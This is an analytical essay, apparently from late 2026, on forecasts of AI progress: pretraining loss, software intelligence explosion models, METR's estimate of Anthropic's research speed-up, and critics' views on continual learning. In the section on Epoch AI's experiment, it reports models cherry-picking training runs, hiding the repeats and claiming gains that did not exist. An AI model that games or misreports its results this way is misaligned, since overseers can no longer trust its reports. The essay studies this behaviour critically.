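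Kaplan gives related reasons for not relying on loss alone. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, and a company could manipulate the figure if a limit depended on it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, but it could still be extremely capable. A limit on loss would also push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning or, as Lorica summarises Anthropic's concern, to spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

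### What to look for in 2027

Pachocki thinks more than a catch-up is possible. He wrote that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027, similar to the one AI had just brought about in mathematics. Lorica takes him to mean that AI would contribute to the discoveries. Pachocki's view carries some weight because he knows OpenAI's unreleased results, but he hedged it with "conceivably", and he leads the research he is describing. The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect, because a computer can check a finished proof quickly, while a new pretraining method has to be tested in training runs, and the most important test is large and expensive.

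The loss itself should soon give some evidence. From GPT-4 to November 2026 it fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of 0.041 a year, which is roughly the pace OpenAI would have kept if the same progress had been steady. Extending that pace and METR's faster one from 0.76 gives very different results:

| Pace after November 2026 | Loss in November 2027 | Reaches 0.68–0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Average since GPT-4 (0.041 a year) | 0.72 | May to November 2028 |
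| METR's rate for 2026 (0.156 a year) | 0.60 | April to May 2027 |

If OpenAI's internal model is already below 0.76, all of these dates move closer. A return to roughly the slower pace would mean that 2026 was a jump, while another year at the faster pace would be hard to explain as a backlog. We could not predict from either result what the new models could do. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each loss level, beginning with fluent conversation at 0.99, but Pachocki matched them after the fact. When the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the chart, he pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

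## Could AI systems that do AI research make the gains come much faster?

AI help with research may have contributed to the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss, and it could also bring the next improvements sooner. Until recently, people found nearly all the small gains in training methods, and companies can hire skilled researchers only so fast. If models can find such gains themselves, each gain produces a better model, which can find the next gain sooner.

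If this loop keeps speeding up while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Progress could then become very fast even if each change were small, which would be another route to the rapid rise Slocum expected.

### How strong the loop has to be

Researchers tend to use up the easy improvements first, so each new gain takes more work than the last. The loop speeds up only if better AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate this balance, a number called *r*:

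*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The inputs are mainly researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments. If efficiency triples each year while inputs double, their growth rates are ln 3 (1.10) and ln 2 (0.69), so *r* is 1.10/0.69, or about 1.6. If inputs quadruple instead, *r* is only 0.8. Estimates of *r* are shaky because published estimates of efficiency gains differ widely. With inputs doubling, a twofold yearly gain gives an *r* of 1, and a tenfold gain gives 3.3.

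In a simple model, software efficiency *S* grows at a rate proportional to *E*/*S*<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *E* is research effort and the divisor represents ideas getting harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort grows in proportion to *S*. Replacing *E* with *S* makes the growth rate proportional to *S*<sup>1−1/*r*</sup>. Each doubling of software efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>1−1/*r*</sup>, which is 1.26 when *r* is 1.5 and 0.74 when *r* is 0.7.

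If the first doubling takes six months, the rest follow like this:

| Doubling of software | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Fifth | 19.7 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Tenth | 87 months | 6 months | 0.75 months |
| All ten together | 27 years | 5 years | 2.2 years |

With *r* at 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 29 months, which is impossible because efficiency must have some upper limit. Progress slows if *r* is 0.7, even though AI still does all the research. So automating research is not enough to cause an explosion, and modest differences in *r* greatly change the outcome.

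### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether such a loop has begun comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

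METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
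| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main analysis includes models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated these from the day most employees could use them. Mowshowitz notes that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it harder to explain the whole change as a single jump at Mythos.

Benchmark scores alone do not establish a doubling. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, and the 95% range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Anthropic also had a slow stretch in 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. METR thinks the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

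METR's doubling depends heavily on evidence the public cannot see. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

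There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's private figures also support METR's judgement. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

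It is harder to establish how much of the speed-up came from AI than to establish that there was one. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of it as of October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write, and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders also can't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic expanded its reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

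### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Doubling a company's overall progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to the amount of help each researcher must be getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation goes like this:

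1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. With compute on its old path, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
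3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the extra labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, the gain must be about tenfold.

Cotra means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

The first step holds up well. If training compute had been growing *k* times as fast as methods on a logarithmic scale, and keeps growing at the same rate, then making overall progress *s* times as fast requires methods to improve *s* + (*s* − 1)*k* times as fast as before. To double the pace of overall progress, methods must improve 2 + *k* times as fast. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods had been improving tenfold a year, this factor is 2.7. If methods had been improving threefold a year, it is 3.5, so Cotra's range is, if anything,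 slightly low.

But METR credits AI with only part of the speed-up. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, close to the 1.7 that Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive from METR's report. Using that share and a *k* between 0.5 and 1, the required labour gain at the start of the speed-up depends strongly on where the truth lies in METR's range:

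| Overall speed-up | Part due to AI | Speed-up in finding better methods | Labour gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 to 1.5 | About 2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.5 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.1 to 3.8 | 10 to 15 |

Giving labour and compute equal weight is also a guess. A 2.5-fold speed-up in methods needs 6.3 times the labour if the two inputs have equal weight, 3.7 times if labour's weight is 70%, and 21 times if it is 30%.

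The third step depends on how long the speed-up has lasted. If *r* is 1.5 and methods used to improve threefold a year, the required labour gain rises from 6.3 to 11 after three months at 2.5 times the old pace, and to 19 after six months. Tenfold is a reasonable round number, but anything from 2 to 20 would be compatible with what METR published.

Cotra finds support in informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff, who put their own gain at about twelvefold. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Staff may also count work they would never have bothered to do without AI, which makes them feel much more productive but adds little to the next model. The agreement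 between ten and twelve is therefore weak support for either number.

Even a fivefold labour gain would be far beyond what most forecasters expected. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November 2026 at under 4%.

### Signs that AI still does poor research on its own

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and organisational investment.

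In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with a steady capability index if the work is also getting harder. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean that models are improving faster. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it used a measured trend, though it can't show what happened afterwards.

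*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models can make a discovery without help. Researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked for a new way to train a language model after pretraining. The aim was to match the gain from a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could search the internet.

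On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure falls to 15% when runs of similar duration are compared. That smaller gain most likely came from copying techniques the model had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported that it did.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking good scores. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. The models' reasoning showed that they knew picking scores this way would inflate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A person would therefore have to check everything such a model produced, which would take back some of the labour it saves.

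The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. The models struggled to implement even a known idea, so coming up with good ideas is only part of the difficulty.

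Kirgis and colleagues found a similar division of labour in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the people who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

These tests are small. Epoch AI used only one invention, and it chose a successful one. Most human research projects also fail to produce anything that good. The results are consistent with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. METR's estimate mainly concerns AI that helps a person, who can supply the judgement and discard bad results. A company could double its pace with such help even if its models still failed Epoch AI's test. But the simple feedback model assumes that AI does all the research, and these results are evidence against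 applying it yet. Anthropic's researchers told METR, however, that they had seen "signs of life" in more independent work.

Some sceptics doubt that the loop could sustain itself, even with full automation. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. Naam still expects very rapid progress, but argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be needed merely to prevent a slowdown. METR's assessment, which came more than a month after Naam published this in September, is evidence that the loop is stronger than Naam estimated.

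### Scarce compute for experiments

An AI system doing research can write an experiment in minutes, but running the experiment still requires chips. Suppose a person takes two days to write an experiment and the computers take three days to run it. Writing it ten times faster cuts the total from 5 days to 3.2, which makes the whole process 1.6 times as fast. Writing it instantly would make the process only 1.7 times as fast.

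Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three stages to see where such limits act. A more capable model adds research labour, the added labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces a more capable model. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have added a lot of labour, but strengthen the case for the other two less.

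The earlier formula can be extended to include these stages. Suppose a 1% gain in software adds *a*% to labour, and 1% more labour adds *b*% to research effort. The loop then speeds up only if *a* × *b* × *r* is greater than 1. In the simple model, *a* and *b* were both 1. But if labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and compute stays fixed, *b* is 0.5. If *a* is still 1 and *r* is 1.5, the product is 0.75, and each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by 11% instead of raising it by 26% as in the simple model.

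An explosion with those values would require *a* to exceed 1.33. That is possible, because better software can make each AI researcher cleverer as well as cheaper to run. A model that judges well which experiments to skip also saves compute. If Cotra's figures are roughly right, the recent growth in labour at Anthropic suggests a high *a*, but nobody outside the company has the data to measure *a*.

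Davidson argues that the speed-up at Anthropic already rules out the strongest view of the compute limit. If all research worked like the five-day experiment, no amount of labour could make methods improve 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast. The argument holds only if extra labour caused the speed-up, which is the part of METR's assessment that outsiders are least able to check. Compute could also still become the main limit later, which Davidson considers the most plausible version of the objection.

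Researchers can get more out of their chips by running many experiments at once, testing ideas on smaller models, or training more efficiently. After the 31-fold speedup in the NanoGPT contest, for example, the same eight chips can do 31 trial runs in the time one used to take. But small trials often give misleading results, and a test at a hundredth the scale of a company's largest run uses the same share of its chips however efficient its training methods are. Thousands of AI systems doing research would also need chips to run on, leaving fewer for their experiments.

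Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no bottleneck in compute or data holding back Anthropic's progress. This is important evidence, but Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic's compute was also still growing quickly, whereas an explosion based on software alone would have to continue with roughly the chips the company already had.

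### Gains that need larger training runs

Growing compute may also have made past research look more productive than it was, because some improvements save more compute in larger models. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a sparse network design that reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10<sup>25</sup>. Researchers who measure the saving after years of growth in compute will credit the design with the full factor of 4. During a software intelligence explosion, the largest training run would hardly grow, so new inventions would deliver less than the past record suggests, and estimates of *r* based on that record would be too high.

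In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the error is small. AI companies probably compare their methods every few months, during which compute doesn't grow by anything like a factor of 100,000. Another of Davidson's invented examples shows how a company could correct for it:

| Comparison | Compute used with the 2026 methods (FLOP) | Compute the 2025 methods would need (FLOP) | Gain |
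|---|---|---|---|
| At the new model's full size | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 |
| At the previous year's scale | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 |

The second comparison holds training compute fixed, as an explosion roughly would. Because *r* depends on growth rates, going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the logarithm from 1.20 to 0.92 and cuts *r* by 24%. An estimate of 1.5 would drop to 1.14, still above the threshold of 1, while an estimate of 1.2 would drop to 0.91, which would imply that progress slows. With these numbers, the correction would matter a good deal unless *r* is comfortably above 1.

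Correcting the measurement also leaves a harder problem, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips might never discover methods that only prove useful at scales nobody has reached. Davidson had raised this possibility two weeks earlier, and took METR's failure to find bottlenecks as evidence against it. He urges companies to train small models with each year's methods and publish the comparison, which could largely settle how big the correction should be.

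### Faster progress without an explosion

Davidson concludes that the evidence now favours accelerating progress somewhat more than before, but that it "still could go either way". Even if the loop never sustains itself, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, because it would add a large amount of labour in a short time. Progress could later slow again as improvements become harder to find.

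How much full automation would add depends on the baseline for Davidson's figure of two to three times. If the baseline is the pace before AI helped with research, Anthropic has already had much of the gain, and full automation would add perhaps another half. It would be odd for AI assistance to provide so much of the benefit while people still make the most important decisions. Either METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high, or Davidson's figure is too low for full automation.

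If the figure is relative to today's pace, progress that now takes two years would take eight to twelve months. That would be as much progress as Greenblatt's large jump, but people would see it arrive through a series of better models.

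## What if general intelligence needs a different kind of learning?

Several critics think language models lack something that no small change could supply. If they are right, faster research on these models would matter less. The critics disagree about what is missing, and some expect a much more sudden rise than Slocum did.

### A learning method like the brain's

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, holds the most radical of these views. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them, and that someone will eventually find a far more powerful method that resembles human learning.

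Byrnes points to the brain as proof that such a method exists. The human genome is small, so the instructions for building a brain that learns can't be very long. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they start out random and all run more or less the same learning method. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. Someone learning to fly a new kind of remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without any change to the brain's design.

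In his view, language models get their abilities mainly by imitating human text. Imitation makes them useful quickly, because the text already contains the results of human thought, but it helps much less beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as children do when they grow up without a grammatical language and create one. This happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on text without grammar would not invent a grammar.

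Byrnes expects a sudden rise because of this difference. An imitator can be useful long before it is generally intelligent. A system that starts from nothing has to climb most of the way to human understanding before it can do anything that language models can't, and by then little work remains. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person was hard, but making it far better than any person took little extra work. His guesses are:

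- 5 to 25 years until the new method arrives
- zero to two years from its first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field
- 0 to 30 person-years of research in that interval, compared with the millions assumed in the scenario *AI 2027*
- about one gaming graphics chip to train a system with human-level ability

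Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the compute developers used for language models in 2022. If GPT-4 is the reference, that is 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Ten H100 chips doing useful work 40% of the time would need about two months, longer than the couple of weeks he has in mind. The rise would far exceed Greenblatt's two-year standard for a large jump and would not depend on AI doing the research.

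### Would the first version be weak?

Greenblatt replied in the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker version of any new method should appear first. Researchers would probably combine it with language models, which would blend its gains into the existing trend. They would also try it on huge clusters before they made it efficient. Greenblatt expects someone to use far more hardware to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He adds that a simple core can still take years to find and refine. Someone could explain most of how modern language models work in a 30-page guide, but developing them took many years of research.

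Byrnes answered that imitation would hinder a brain-like learner, because an imitator learns to repeat a baffling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would. This is a fair point about crude copying, but people also learn a lot from one another's examples, and developers would have strong commercial reasons to find a way of combining imitation with brain-like learning that worked.

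Evolution is another reason to expect weak early versions. It works in small steps, so most parts of the brain's method must have been useful before the whole was complete. But engineers might not rediscover the parts in the order they evolved, so their system might not work until the last part is in place, like a steam engine copied piece by piece.

Greenblatt also questions the comparison with AlphaZero. Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. From AlphaZero's training, he estimates that ten times the compute improved it by two to four standard deviations of human players' skill. Going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the level of top experts, so the same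 improvement would take about 38,000 times as much compute.

Even that need not make the rise slow, because companies already have enormous data centres. What matters is how efficient the method is when it first reaches the level of a skilled person. The table compares two cases with Nesov's estimate of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest run of 2026:

| Compute the first skilled version needs (FLOP) | Compute still available | Further gain at 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase |
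|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, as Byrnes expects | 65,000 times more | 5.8 |
| 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, if it is 1,000 times less efficient | 65 times more | 2.2 |

The full climb is 5.5 standard deviations. If Byrnes is right about efficiency, a company could complete it with the chips it already has, even at Greenblatt's slow rate. In the less efficient case, the company would run out of compute less than halfway up and have to improve the method or build more data centres.

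Greenblatt seems more likely to be right, since researchers rarely build the most efficient version of anything first. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, though his counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

### Templates and odd mistakes

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, also expected language models to fall short, but for a reason that is easier to test. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, March 2025) argues that a model matches each problem to templates from its training. In Ruthenis's view, more training adds templates, so people take longer to notice the model's limits, but it still can't keep a long project on course once the work no longer resembles anything it has seen. People instead build a new picture of the problem and correct it until it fits.

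His predictions have had mixed results:

| Ruthenis's prediction in March 2025 | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Larger pretrained models would bring only subtle improvements | OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved until early 2026, then fell sharply |
| RL would not meaningfully spread beyond fields with easily checked answers | The clearest gains came in mathematics and programming, and METR still found models weaker at work that needs judgement |
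| Reports of models innovating on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong for mathematics in 2026 |
| Language models would still be only tools in the 2030s | Undecided |

Ruthenis expected the case for other views to collapse by the end of 2025, and it did not. But his view was closer to Slocum's than his tone suggests. He thought that few insights were missing and that one of them might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture".

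A month later, Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) collected mistakes that seemed too simple for such capable models. Sotala gave several models a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three grid and asked for the shortest solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made pieces vanish and reappear. GPT-4.5 moved pieces about until they were in place, then said 30 moves was the minimum. The correct answer is 15. The pieces have to travel at least 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 squares in total, and each move shifts one piece by one square.

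Claude was capable of solving the puzzle. When Sotala first asked how to find the shortest solution in general, it named a suitable algorithm. He then gave it the puzzle, and it wrote a program that found the 15 moves. Claude also made a mistake in a story about federal agents investigating a haunted hospital. It had them pose as health inspectors, although they already had the legal authority to enter. It identified the problem as soon as Sotala mentioned it. Sotala thought such mistakes suggested that models apply a familiar pattern without really taking account of the situation.

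He expected companies to fix these examples, and wrote in advance that their success would not change his mind. That stance guards against mistaking a patch for general ability, but also makes the theory hard to refute. Questions that no developer has seen are a better test. One person Sotala quoted had kept ten logic puzzles private for about two years. DeepSeek's model solved two of them and o3-mini solved three.

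Part of the puzzle's difficulty came from its format. A reader tried it by typing, without drawing or copying, and repeatedly lost track of the pieces before finding a 15-move solution. The reader later gave the puzzle to the full o3, which solved it by writing a search program.

Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture, but soon afterwards he cut this to 30% at most after discussing it with readers. He had also said that he would take language models more seriously as a route to AGI if larger models began to generalise better again. OpenAI's falling loss and the gains from larger models in 2026 are some evidence of this, although neither measures the common sense that his examples required.

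### Learning on the job

A more practical objection is that most language models stop learning when training ends. They lack continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. If a user explains something in one conversation, the model can't use it in the next unless the surrounding software has saved a note.

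Patel called this a fundamental gap in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his own podcast, and found it hard to get anything like normal human work out of the models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he argued that companies outside programming were getting little value from AI because the models lacked necessary abilities, not because new technology always spreads slowly.

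Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body, which he can read but never absorb. To teach a model something properly, developers retrain it on the old material as well as the new. The article likens this to relearning to drive from the first lesson in order to learn to park. Training on new material alone takes less computing power but tends to damage skills the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

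Learning from little data is a separate ability from learning continually, since a model could update itself every night and still need thousands of examples of each lesson. Companies can partly work around this by paying for the inefficient training once and then running millions of copies of the model. This fails when few examples exist, as with the habits of a single office or client.

Byrnes thinks that imitation cannot, in principle, provide continual learning. Suppose a model had to imitate a student through a year of a new subject. To predict the student's answers in week 50, it would need to have learned what the student learned in the first 49 weeks, so something in the system has to do that learning. But *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026) leaves open whether developers could add a separate program that gathers experience and retrains the model in a loop.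 If that worked, Byrnes says, the learning would come from the added program, not imitation. That may be right, but where the learning comes from hardly matters for Slocum's claim, since adding such a loop could be the sort of manageable change Slocum had in mind.

Engineers are working on three approaches. The simplest saves notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of past chats in 2025. The second periodically retrains models on what they have done. A reader of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) suggested that a million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience for training its successor. That would total over 19,000 years. The third changes the network so that it adjusts some of its own weights as it reads. End-to-end test-time training, for example, prepares a model in advance to learn well from such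 adjustments.

One of Byrnes's critics had long argued that models would need to update their weights to make much progress, but found that this belief had made his predictions worse. He now leans towards thinking that occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning will be enough. Developers still have to work out how to turn ordinary work into useful lessons and how to add those lessons to a model without harming its other abilities.

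Researchers have only begun to measure progress on continual learning. Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, argued in a 2026 talk that standard benchmarks measure how capable agents are but not how much they learn. His work on benchmarks for continual learning covers how efficiently agents query databases, how they handle changing conditions, and how their memories fail. Suppose one agent scores 70% on each of three related tasks, while another scores 50%, 65% and 80% in turn. The first agent would do better on a benchmark with only the first task, but an employer would soon prefer the second agent because it is improving.

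### Can a model teach itself?

Learning from experience also requires a way to tell good experience from bad. If a model gives a certain answer 60% of the time and trains on a large, unfiltered sample of its own answers, it will still give that answer 60% of the time. If it instead favours its most likely answers, it becomes more confident in them whether or not they are true.

In reply to the reader who suggested pooling the experience of a million copies, Byrnes considers a better version of the idea, in which the model thinks about a question and then trains only on its conclusion. He expects this to work a little at first and then go wrong, because the model would learn some mistakes and use them to judge later conclusions.

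A simple calculation shows what this prediction depends on. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, a judge accepts some answers and rejects others, and the model learns to answer as the accepted ones do:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 30% | 82% | 93% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
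| 60% | 90% | 50% | 40% |

The first row describes an ideal proof checker, although real training learns less perfectly from it. The second row shows that a flawed judge can be good enough if it is right more often than not. Byrnes's prediction matches the last row, where the judge rates a plausible mistake above the truth. A model judging its own work is most likely to do this on questions it misunderstands. People's work need not resemble the last row, because experiments, customers and human reviewers can supply outside corrections. But those corrections are slower and vaguer than a proof checker's.

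RL also gives the model little information per answer. A program that marks a 10,000-token answer right or wrong provides at most one bit, while human text of the same length shows the model the correct next token 10,000 times. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) uses this as part of its argument. But the amount of information is a poor guide to its value. Reasoning training greatly raised the scores of OpenAI's models while barely changing how well they predicted text.

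### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest form of the template theory implies that models cannot have original ideas. Mathematics is a good place to test this because a proof checker can rule out that people are mistaking a meaningless argument for a valid one.

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line to 67.2%. Scientific American reported that Claude had tried 650 ideas that did not work and had used 60 copies of itself to check its approaches. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis itself. The same month, the essay *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*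 (2026) described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof that he and Claude had found by a different route. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis. Alpöge's account and the later checks show roughly who did what:

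| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Plan to combine two ideas from a simpler problem | Alpöge, working with Claude |
| Finding the matching situation in the real problem | Alpöge guided this |
| Many of the ideas that completed the argument | Claude |
| Formal version in Lean | Alpöge and Claude |
| Checking | Outside mathematicians, with proof checkers |
| Readable explanation | People and several AI models, unfinished |

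Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler number system, using a method that depends on something happening many times at a single point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in long chains of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or 1,000 links for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

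This refutes the claim that language models cannot have original ideas, at least in mathematics. The proof builds on earlier work, but so do people's proofs. It is also stronger evidence against Ruthenis's view than his later writing would suggest. In March 2025 he said that solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions. In October 2025 he still thought there was about an 80% chance that language models could not even automate their own improvement. But he thought they could largely automate formal proofs without becoming AGI, because they could draw on many known results without inventing new concepts. Claude's proposals look more like invention than like looking up an obscure theorem.

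Byrnes had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time despite a large reward. He noted that many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. The proof of the hypothesis supports him to some extent, because a shorter version, of about 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a check of the shorter version. The proof is harder to reconcile with his prediction that language models would help to find the next learning method only as ordinary tools do, like a search engine or a programming library.

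Byrnes's main objection, about building on one's own discoveries for years, still holds in a narrower form. In his 2026 interview he argued that models can't keep building new concepts on one another when those concepts exist only in the text in front of them. Seventeen million lines are far more than a model can take in at once, so a large body of checked files can evidently substitute in part for memory. But Lean also kept false steps out of the results that later work relied on, and Byrnes had specifically contrasted language models with people who invented mathematics without proof assistants.

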